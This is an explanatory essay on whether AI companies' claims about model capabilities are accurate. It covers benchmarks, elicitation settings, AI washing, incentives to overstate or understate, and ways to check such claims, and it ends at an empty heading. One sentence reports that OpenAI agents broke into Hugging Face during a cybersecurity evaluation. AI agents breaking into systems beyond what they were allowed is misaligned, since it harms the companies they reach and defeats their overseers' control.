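# Are AI companies' statements about their models accurate, and who can hold them to account?

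## What capability statements are and where companies make them

A capability statement is a public claim by a company about what its AI model can or cannot do, now or soon. AI companies release new models several times a year and publish such claims with each release, for example that the model can write software, review contracts or find security holes. Customers use these statements to decide what to buy, investors to decide what to fund and governments to decide what to regulate. Few of them can check the claims themselves, and companies have reasons to overstate what their models can do and sometimes to understate it.

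An overstatement is a capability statement that leads its audience to think the model can do more than the evidence shows. An understatement leads the audience to think the model can do less than the company has reason to believe. Silence can have the same effect if the audience draws that conclusion from it. Overstatement overlaps with AI washing, which means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI or what its AI can do, usually to attract investors or customers.

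A capability statement is about a particular model, so it is easier to check than much other talk about AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, found that 52.5% of abstracts made claims about "AI" or "LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots) as a class, although the researchers who wrote them had tested specific models with specific settings. Nobody can check a claim such as "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning" without knowing which model and settings it refers to.

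### Present ability, future ability and danger

Most capability statements describe what a model does now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program operates without seeing its source code. The post also calls Astra the world's most intelligent model. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, distinguishes a criterion, which testers can measure directly, from a construct, an abstract quality such as intelligence that they can only infer. The SRE-Bench score is a criterion, while "most intelligent" is a claim about a construct. But OpenAI's own results table gives Astra 61.2 points on an intelligence index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, below the 65.7 points of Claude Fable 5.1, from the rival developer Anthropic.

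Companies also report single feats. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new models had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Such a feat shows that a model can do something, but not how often it would succeed at similar work.

Statements about future ability are forecasts. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that more capable models would arrive in the coming months. No test can show whether a forecast is correct when a company makes it, but outsiders can still ask whether the company believed it and had grounds for it.

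Statements about danger usually refer to a safety framework, a published plan in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and explains what it will do if it finds them. For example, OpenAI announced that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The same skill is also a selling point, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software helps people patch them as well as exploit them. Developers can even use the same benchmark both to promote a model and to test it for danger. Anthropic put Claude 4's score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, near the top of its launch post in May 2025. In the system card for the same models, Anthropic listed a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among its tests for dangerous autonomy.

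Statements about safeguards and incidents are separate from capability statements, and they bear on accuracy only where they show or hide what a model can do. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, hid some of what it could do. Anthropic used classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests, to pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

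Outside testers could encounter the weaker model far more often. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, and the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%.

Incidents can reveal what models are able to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, which are models set to work on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the evaluator METR described in an August 2026 investigation. An account of the break-in is mainly about what went wrong, but it is also evidence that the models could get into a real company's systems.

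### Benchmarks, elicitation and system cards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 problems from real software projects. The model edits the project's code, and its solution counts as correct if it passes tests the model has not seen.

The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing time that testers give the model. For example, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games made by the foundation ARC Prize, which also published the report. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses (software that connects a model to its task). With the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7%. With a harness that preserved the model's private reasoning between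 moves and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9%. It still scored 96.7% with the second harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

Weak elicitation can therefore make a capable model score poorly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two settings raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to test every developer's model under the same conditions, and now publishes both results. Both positions are reasonable, and readers need to know which harness produced a score before comparing it with another.

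Elicitation also includes the time and money spent on each task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first on the firm's index, with 65 points, at a setting that took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task. A customer who pays for less computing may get weaker performance.

Developers report many of these details in a system card, which they publish with a model to describe its test results, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, OpenAI's internal use of the models, and biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI assesses these capabilities against the levels in its safety framework.

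### Channels and audiences

The same company speaks to different audiences through different channels, and the amount of checking before publication varies a great deal.

| Channel | Main audience | Usual checking before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Customers, developers, journalists | Company staff; selected customers may try the model early |
| Benchmark table | Developers, analysts, investors | Company staff run most tests; some benchmark makers run their own |
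| Demonstration video | Customers, general public | Company staff choose and edit the footage |
| System card | Researchers, officials, specialist journalists | Company safety staff; outside testers sometimes assess particular risks |
| Executive's interview or social media post | General public, investors | Often none, though an interviewer can challenge a claim |
| Sales page | Buyers | Marketing staff, sometimes lawyers |
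| Securities filing | Investors | Executives and lawyers; also the underwriting banks when the company sells shares |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Officials | Company staff and lawyers; officials may ask questions afterwards |

Early access is a limited check on a launch post because the company can keep changing the model until release. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers had complained of unproductive loops and abandoned tasks. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied on X that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, and that some reviewers had probably missed them. If so, those reviewers had tested an earlier version than the one released.

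Launch posts can also change after publication. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the Fortune journalist Emily Forlini compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra post and found that OpenAI had altered five of its metrics. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that last-minute revisions are normal because the model version, the harness and the grading are all still changing. He suggested that companies should explain any revision to a published figure.

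Companies tend to put the conditions behind a benchmark table in the small print. OpenAI noted under its Astra table that each score was the maximum at any level of reasoning effort, so scores on different rows may come from different settings. It also noted that its research set-up might produce slightly different output from ChatGPT. Demonstration videos need the same care. OpenAI disclosed that its Astra clips were edited excerpts, and Anthropic's film of Fable 5 completing a Pokémon game is a time-lapse. Both companies' videos show successes but not how many runs failed.

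A system card can explain test methods in more detail, but the developer still decides what to include. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford checked Astra's card for the method behind its internal hallucination benchmark, which tests how often the model makes things up. They found "barely any details" and no count of the test items, TNW reported.

Companies often make their boldest claims on sales pages. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collects examples from companies that sell schools software for detecting AI-written text. Pangram advertised 99.98% accuracy, and GPTZero advertised 99.76% with false alarms in 0.08% of cases. These figures came from the vendors' own marketing or tests, and a school's essays may differ from the texts in those tests.

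Securities filings receive closer legal scrutiny than statements in any other public channel. However, auditors examine a company's accounts, not its benchmark scores, and the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission may question a filing but do not vouch for it. A confidential report to a regulator is not strictly a capability statement, because the public never sees it. It is still useful for comparison because it records what the company told people with the power to ask for more information.

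### Four ways a statement can be wrong

A false statement is untrue when the company makes it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes ScaleFactor, a startup that attracted investors by claiming its AI could replace accountants for small businesses. According to former employees, dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand, which would also make the claim an example of AI washing, or exaggerating the use of AI.

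A half-truth is a true statement that misleads by leaving something out. In its launch table, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores are genuine, but as TNW pointed out, Sol's came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had run Astra with its own harness, but it didn't mention there how Sol got its score, so even a careful reader could miss the mismatch.

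Where a company puts a caveat can matter as much as whether it gives one. In 2018, Amazon said that police should set its face-recognition service, Rekognition, to a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%. Raji and colleagues found that Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85% and had left the stricter advice in manuals that users did not read. The example is old, but companies still put important conditions where few customers look.

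An honest error is a wrong statement by someone who believed it. François Chollet of ARC Prize appears to have made one when he posted that Astra's standard score was 66%, while the foundation's own table had 62.7%. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an error was honest. The hallucination rate in Astra's launch post was 4.2% in the first archived copy, 2% later that day, and then 4.2% again. Those changes don't show whether anyone meant to flatter the model.

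Other statements start out accurate but go out of date. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The developer of either model could truthfully have said then that its model could barely play the benchmark's games. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard harness, and anyone still citing the spring scores as a guide to the best models would have been badly wrong.

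Benchmarks also become less reliable over time. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By OpenAI's figures, the best models' pass rate on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken and withdrawn the recommendation. An old score on either test may still be correct but no longer support the claim a company based on it.

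### An invented example

Suppose a company advertises a coding model that "resolves 80% of real software issues, matching expert engineers". Its staff got the 80% by giving the model eight attempts at each task in a benchmark and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On a single attempt, the model solves 62%. The advertisement does not mention the number of attempts. The company also sends a regulator a confidential report that includes only the 62% figure.

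Real companies publish pairs of numbers like these. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified, and 80.2% with extra computing power. For the higher figure, Anthropic sampled several attempts, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, used a scoring model to choose one of the rest, and ran only that one against the hidden tests. Anthropic explained this method in an appendix. The invented company's method was more generous because it used the hidden tests to pick out the successful attempt, which a customer with a new problem could not do. OpenAI published Astra's single-attempt score on SRE-Bench together with the 99.2% that the model reached within four attempts.

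Real companies also compare their models with experts. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met or exceeded human experts 70.9% of the time on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks. That claim includes a named test and a rate, while the invented advertisement omits who the expert engineers were, which issues they worked on and how long they had.

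## Why companies overstate and understate

The invented company advertised 80% to customers and reported 62% to its regulator. It measured both figures, and it had something to gain from each choice. Real AI companies also have reasons to sound stronger to some people and weaker to others.

### Pressures to overstate

Building a leading model costs so much that companies must raise money long before they make a profit. *The Signal or the Noise* (2026) studied 16,713 US startups outside the AI industry between 2010 and 2024. It found that those making claims about AI did better at raising money but were less likely to reach a successful exit, such as a sale or a stock-market listing. The startups that made these claims may have differed in other ways, so the claims may not have caused their fundraising success. But the pattern is what one would expect if investors gave weight to claims that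 were a poor guide to a startup's quality.

Listed companies also have a share price to support. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, grouped suspected AI washing by Chinese listed firms under five motives: profiting from a higher share price, winning government support, competing for customers, managing reputation and easing a funding shortage. Firms with the first motive tended to talk up AI just before they issued new shares.

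AI developers also compete for researchers, and impressive results help them recruit. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman praised an OpenAI model's proof in May 2026. In July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, he announced that he was leaving academia for OpenAI, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The article doesn't attribute his move to the proof. Noga Alon of Princeton suggested that mathematicians join AI companies partly for the pay and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is".

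Companies also hurry to launch before their rivals. A company that waits for outside testers may release its model after a competitor and lose customers and press coverage. OpenAI, for instance, changed GPT-6.2 at the last minute, which left little time to repeat tests or correct the launch post.

### Pressures to understate

Some legal duties apply only to sufficiently powerful models. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses one if its training used more than a set amount of computing. A developer whose model exceeds that amount can still argue to the European Commission that the model is an exception, and describing its abilities modestly would help the developer's case.

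A company's own safety framework can have the same effect. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development as well for one at the "Critical" level. A company therefore avoids work and delay when a test result falls just under a threshold. Companies do not always give in to this pressure, since OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity.

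Liability and public alarm can also give companies reasons to understate what their models can do. If a company has written that its agents can break into real systems, it will struggle to argue that a later break-in was unforeseeable. A company that boasts that its models can replace office workers may attract investors but also encourage politicians to regulate it.

Companies also keep their models' abilities secret from rivals. Until May 2026, hobbyists and students using public models had produced most of the new AI results on a well-known list of mathematical problems. OpenAI then announced a much more important result from an internal model. Anyone judging the company by its public models would have underestimated what it could do.

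*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reviews several further reasons for silence that economists have found in other industries. A seller may avoid testing a product so that nobody can later demand the results. A drug company may not disclose health risks because it fears lawsuits. A seller may even hold back good news, because customers who have seen one result will ask why the next is missing. An AI developer that publishes biological-weapons test results with every model would face that question the first time it left them out.

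Understatement is harder to document than overstatement. Customers can discover that a product does less than its maker promised, but few outsiders get to use an ability the company has kept secret.

A company can face both pressures at once. Wen and Guo describe firms that use cautious language in their annual reports while making bolder claims in promotional videos and on social media. The invented company does something similar when it gives each audience the figure that suits the company, 80% for the customer and 62% for the regulator. The customer needs the 62%, since a single attempt is closer to normal use. The regulator also needs the 80%, because someone misusing the model could try eight times and keep whatever worked.

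### What silence and cheap claims reveal

An economic argument called unravelling suggests that companies gain little by keeping quiet. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose a model's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The company knows the number and can prove it cheaply. It may stay silent but cannot lie, and it wants customers to think the number is high.

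If every company stayed silent, customers would guess the average, 3. Companies with a 4 or a 5 are above that guess, so they would do better by publishing their scores. Customers would then know that a silent company has a 1, 2 or 3, and their guess would fall to 2. Companies with a 3 would then publish, which would lower the guess to 1.5, so companies with a 2 would publish too. In the end, only companies with a 1 would have nothing to gain by publishing, and customers would correctly assume that any silent company has a 1.

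The argument depends on several assumptions that often fail for AI, the first being that claims are easy to verify. Checking a capability claim can require access to the model, expert graders and a lot of computing. Milgrom returned to the problem in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), which opens with an investor watching a company demonstrate impressive new technology. Such a demonstration proves only that the technology worked once, in conditions the seller chose.

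Customers must also know that the company has a result to hide. Suppose half the companies in the example never ran the test. Their models have an average quality of 3, so customers cannot assume the worst about a company that publishes no score. Companies that scored 1 or 2 now stay silent because customers cannot tell them from the untested ones, and the average quality among all the silent companies is about 2.6. Companies that scored 3 or more still publish. An AI company chooses from hundreds of benchmarks and many ways of running each, so outsiders seldom know which results it has.

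Finally, the argument assumes that everyone agrees which results are good news. Customers may want a model that finds software flaws well, while a regulator may demand restrictions because of the same skill. If companies spoke only to regulators, unravelling would work in reverse. Companies with the least dangerous models would publish first, and regulators would treat silence as a sign of danger. But public statements reach both groups, so when a company leaves out a cybersecurity score, outsiders can't tell whether its model is weak or alarmingly strong.

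People can be too trusting even when the assumptions hold. Jin and colleagues tested a version of the five-number game on 324 people over 45 rounds. Senders could reveal a secret number or withhold it, but could not lie, and they earned more when receivers guessed high. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, as the theory predicts. Most senders with a 2 withheld it, which was in their interest because receivers guessed too high when they saw no number.

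Receivers learned to distrust silence fully only in the version where players switched roles and saw the true number after every round. Telling them late in the session how often senders disclosed each number was not enough. Buyers of AI models rarely get feedback that good, since they never see the results a company left out. We can't tell from the experiment how large the effect would be in a real market, where buyers have other information and more at stake.

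The game also ruled out lying. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it brings the speaker no expense or penalty, whether it is true or false. If investors funded any startup that called its model the best, startups with weak models would say so as readily as those with strong ones, and sensible investors would learn nothing from the phrase. Cheap talk can still inform people when the speaker and the listener want the same outcome. A statement can also be informative if the speaker would risk more by making it falsely, such as a lawsuit or a lost customer. "The world's most intelligent model" is close to cheap talk. A score on a named public benchmark is more informative because a rival or tester may try to reproduce it.

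### Words and investment in China

*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) argues that exaggeration brings a short-term gain and a later loss of trust, but offers no data. Several 2026 studies of Chinese companies provide some. The most detailed, *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026), compares what roughly 2,300 firms said about AI with what they invested between 2018 and mid-2025. The firms were listed in mainland China and worked outside finance, software and IT services.

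Wen and Guo measured how much a firm talked about AI by counting how often 142 AI-related terms appeared in company reports and investor materials. They then used a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to score how far the text exaggerated what the accompanying charts showed. A high exaggeration score raised the firm's score for AI talk. They measured investment by combining the share of a firm's patents that were for substantive inventions, its spending on software and similar assets, and the share of its pay that went to technical staff.

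Firms that talked more about AI went on to invest more than firms that talked less. But when Wen and Guo compared each firm with its own past, a rise in its AI talk did not predict a rise in its investment. Among firms that were short of finance, more talk was followed by slightly less investment.

In the seven days around an earnings announcement, share returns were about 1.3 percentage points higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk, after allowing for the wider market. Over 180 days, talk no longer had a clear effect on its own, while firms with more real investment did much better. Wen and Guo flagged a firm as AI washing if its talk was in the top 30% for its industry and its investment over the next four quarters was below the median. Among flagged firms, the same increase in talk went with a 180-day return about 7 points lower. The paper's introduction describes a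 gain lasting three to six months, but the only gain measured in its results table is the seven-day one.

Short-term institutions bought more shares in firms that talked about AI, and more still if the firm was flagged. Long-term institutions, such as social security funds and large mutual funds, held more shares in firms that invested in AI and reduced their holdings in flagged firms that talked about it a lot. Wen and Guo think the long-term institutions spotted the problem by visiting the companies, although they acknowledge that the holdings data are only indirect evidence of this.

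The flag weakens both the price result and the claim that long-term investors detected washing, because it uses investment from the four quarters after the firm's statements, which overlap with the 180 days of returns. If a firm lost a major customer in that time, its share price and investment could both fall even though it had been honest about its plans. Investors might then have sold because of the lost customer.

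The flag also doesn't show how many firms are dishonest. It marked 12.4% of the observations, but cut-offs at the top 30% for talk and the bottom 50% for investment would mark about 15% even if the two were unrelated. In their other study, of 88,412 observations from 4,892 firms, Wen and Guo also labelled 12.4% as AI washing. Findings by China's securities regulator confirmed violations in only 1.4%. The regulator surely missed some cases, so the true rate could be much higher.

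Some evidence makes opportunism more plausible. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, firms that already talked a lot about AI but invested little in it talked about it even more and fell further behind on investment. Such firms would normally drift back towards the average, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Flagged firms had also talked unusually often about blockchain and the metaverse during earlier technology booms.

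In *AI washing*, Yang (2026) used data on Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2024 and found that a firm's value rose with AI washing up to a point and then fell. This fits the idea that mild exaggeration can benefit a company while heavy exaggeration harms it. None of this evidence measures the accuracy of an AI developer's benchmark claims. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* left out software and IT companies because AI is part of their main business, and its investment measure includes patents and staff that may have little to do with AI.

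### How a literature search became a breakthrough

A capability claim usually passes through several people before the public sees it. The researchers know the conditions under which the model was tested. Communications staff look for a headline and may cut those conditions to get one. An executive then shortens the message again for social media. The people at the end of this chain often know the least about the test and have the largest audience.

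In October 2025, OpenAI staff posting on social media turned a true statement about Erdős problems into a false one in about a week. These are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. On October 12, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck praised GPT-5 Pro's literature search and joked that it had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. As eWeek's *GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) recounts, the mathematician Mark Sellke followed with ten more problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

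The change from "listed as open" to "previously unsolved" made the claim false. Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted the post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*.

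His explanation is believable. On Christmas morning that year, an undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, and his friend Liam Price thought they had used AI to solve Erdős problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. They made much the same mistake as Weil, though they had no company to promote. Weil would have avoided his error if he had messaged Sellke first. Incentives can still matter when everyone is honest, because people tend to check welcome news less carefully than unwelcome news.

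OpenAI's researchers soon gave a more exact account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which classified the Erdős work as literature search and said they had told the model to search the internet for existing solutions. Bloom thought the model's ability to search the literature was impressive enough without exaggeration.

AI has since done what Weil's post described, and much more. In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. According to Quanta Magazine, a team led by Google DeepMind reported the same month that its system had found four new solutions and rediscovered nine old ones. Weil's post had not distinguished new solutions from rediscovered ones.

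In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the maximum grew only slightly faster than *n*. The model constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014, which is small but enough to refute the conjecture. Outside mathematicians, including Bloom, checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* contrasted this care with the October post.

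On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof-checkers the next day. Weil's claim about GPT-5 is still false, but it is more than a year out of date as evidence that AI cannot solve open problems.

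### Whether warnings of danger are advertising

AI companies also warn that their models are dangerous, and some critics regard these warnings as advertising. A customer who hears that a model could help attack a power grid may conclude that it is capable enough to handle their own company's accounts. The news media often connect danger and capability themselves. After the Riemann proof, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether the proof marked the beginning of superintelligence.

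Critics who say that companies exaggerate danger for publicity can point to GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 because it feared misuse. The decision brought the company wide coverage, and it released the full model that November. GPT-2 was far weaker than the models people now use every day. Warnings may also help a company by encouraging rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using warnings this way in October 2025.

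Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that startups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. Developers can also argue that frightening the public is a risky way to sell software, since it invites regulation and may drive away cautious buyers. People without AI products to sell have issued similar warnings. In 2023, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton's and Bengio's support shows that people can hold this view without a commercial motive, but it doesn't reveal the executives' motives.

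Promotion and concern can appear in the same document. After presenting its unit distance result, OpenAI wrote that the progress "reinforces the urgency we feel" about aligning very intelligent systems. Either sincere researchers or a marketing department might write that, and publishing it requires no sacrifice, so it does little to show whether the motive was concern or promotion.

A company's warnings about its models are more credible when it acts on them against its own interests. Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5 kept some outside testers from evaluating it fully, and a company interested only in publicity would be unlikely to want worse benchmark results. But restrictions can also help a company commercially. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, it gave up sales but also made the model look exclusive.

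Outsiders can also compare what a company tells different audiences. If it warns the public about a dangerous ability, the same warning should appear in its reports to regulators and its advice to customers. If a company talks of catastrophe in interviews but plays down the same risk when a regulator proposes a binding rule, outsiders have good reason to suspect marketing or lobbying. The warning should also name an ability and a test, so that someone else can check it. For example, the company should say that a model can break into a particular kind of system, not just that "our next model may be too powerful." A company may sincerely believe a warning that it also profits from, and a warning it published for attention may still be correct.

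## Testing a statement for overstatement

Readers can check many capability statements for overstatement without using the model themselves. They need the statement, its footnotes and any results that outsiders have published, and they can work through seven steps:

1. Restate the claim so that it could turn out to be false.
2. Find the test behind it.
3. Ask whether the test measures the ability claimed.
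4. Check how many attempts, which tools and how much computing time the model had.
5. Look for results that the company left out.
6. Check any comparison with people.
7. Look for a repeat of the test by outsiders.

The first three steps follow the questions in Stanford HAI's guide: what someone claims, what they tested and whether the two match. The other four are needed because even a relevant test can make a model look better than it is.

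### Restating the claim and finding the test

The invented company's advertisement, "resolves 80% of real software issues, matching expert engineers", makes two claims. Suppose the benchmark behind it has 500 tasks, like SWE-bench Verified. The first claim then becomes "on these 500 tasks, the model writes a change that passes the hidden tests at least 80% of the time". The second becomes "expert engineers, given the same tasks and a stated amount of time, also solve about 80%". Either could be false. A reader couldn't write these sentences from the advertisement alone, because it doesn't specify a benchmark, a number of attempts or any engineers.

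Some statements are too vague to test, and lawyers call such vague praise "puffery". TNW reported that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed test, so no result could show the declaration to be false. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

Other claims depend on the meaning of one word. In 2023 and 2024, companies selling legal research software promised lawyers that it would avoid hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". If the phrase meant only that each link led to a real document, the claim may have been nearly true. But most lawyers would also expect the cited case to support the answer.

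In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in this wider sense. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They registered their 202 legal questions before running the test, so they could not select questions the tools had answered badly, and they checked the answers by hand. The three tools, one from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. When the researchers asked the LexisNexis tool about opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

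All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 working without a legal database, so the vendors were right that their method helped. Some questions had false premises or concerned recent changes in the law, so the rates may be higher than a lawyer would see in everyday work, but that doesn't justify a promise of 100%. LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test, and the 2024 figures are too old to quote for the products on sale in late 2026.

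Sometimes there is no test behind a company's claim for a reader to check. In December 2023, Google launched its Gemini models with a video in which the model seemed to chat with someone in real time while watching them draw a duck and play rock, paper, scissors. Google told Bloomberg that it had given the model still images and typed prompts. The video's description disclosed only that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers. A Google blog post showed that the prompt for rock, paper, scissors had included the hint "it's a game".

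Gemini did produce the answers, but viewers could not tell from the video how often it succeeded or whether it could follow live video at all. This case is also out of date, because in 2025 Google let users talk to Gemini about what their phone's camera was showing. The demonstration was not a benchmark, so there is no later score to compare it with.

### What the test measures

A test can be well run and still not support the claim a company bases on it. A Stanford HAI guide gives the example of a model that does arithmetic accurately. Its score on an arithmetic test supports the claim that people can use it as a calculator, but not that it is intelligent. The guide makes the same point about GPQA, a respected set of multiple-choice science questions that companies have used to support broad claims about reasoning.

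The phrase "real software issues" in the invented advertisement is broader than what SWE-bench Verified measures. The benchmark's projects are all public and written in Python, and each issue comes with a written description and ready-made tests. A customer's problem may involve private code in another language, a vague complaint from a user and no tests. The word "resolves" may also overstate the result, because a change can pass the tests and still be so hard to read that an engineer would reject it. The evidence supports a claim about issues like those in the benchmark, and customers have to judge how similar their own are.

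A model may also have seen the answers, or discussions of them, during training. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI also built a version of the test using only flaws from the previous three months, which is a useful check for this kind of exposure. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%.

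Astra may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder; the two scores don't show which. Either way, the 100% score did not mean that Astra could exploit almost any flaw. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the lower score, which is still a large improvement over Sol. During the newer test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Customers could not get either result from the version OpenAI sells. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests without the safeguards it adds for the public, and the released model refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit. Readers should therefore ask whether the company used the right test and whether it tested the model it sells.

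### Attempts, tools and computing time

The invented company's two figures are both true because they measure different things. The model solves 310 of the 500 tasks on a single attempt and 400 at least once in eight attempts.

The gap between the figures also means that some tasks must be much harder for the model than others. If it had a 62% chance on every task and each attempt were independent, its eight-attempt score would be above 99.9% (1 − 0.38^8), but it reaches only 80%. For example, it might always solve 50% of the tasks, have a 40% chance on each of another 30% and never solve the remaining 20%. Its single-attempt score would then be 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 62%. With eight attempts it would solve nearly all of the middle group and score about 80%.

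More attempts therefore help with the middle group but not with the hardest tasks. Even in the middle group, a customer without the hidden tests would have to read and try the solutions to find one that works.

In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, for example, the research group Epoch AI reports running OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 problems in the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded raised the total to eight (17%).

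Scores also vary by chance, because a benchmark is a sample of the tasks its makers could have chosen. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion solved and n is the number of tasks. For 62% of 500 tasks, that is √(0.62 × 0.38/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the model would probably score between 58% and 66% on a large set of similar tasks. The margin at 80% is about 3.5 points, so chance in the choice of tasks could not plausibly explain the 18-point difference between the two figures.

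Small benchmarks have much wider margins of error. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on 48 problems, and the same formula gives a margin of about 9 points either way, so a rival a few points ahead or behind might be no better or worse. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the kind the reader cares about, so it doesn't account for the difference when a customer's software is unlike anything in the benchmark.

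Tools and computing time can affect a score even more than the number of attempts, as Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. ARC Prize labels each result with the harness that produced it and publishes replays of the model's runs.

### Results the company left out

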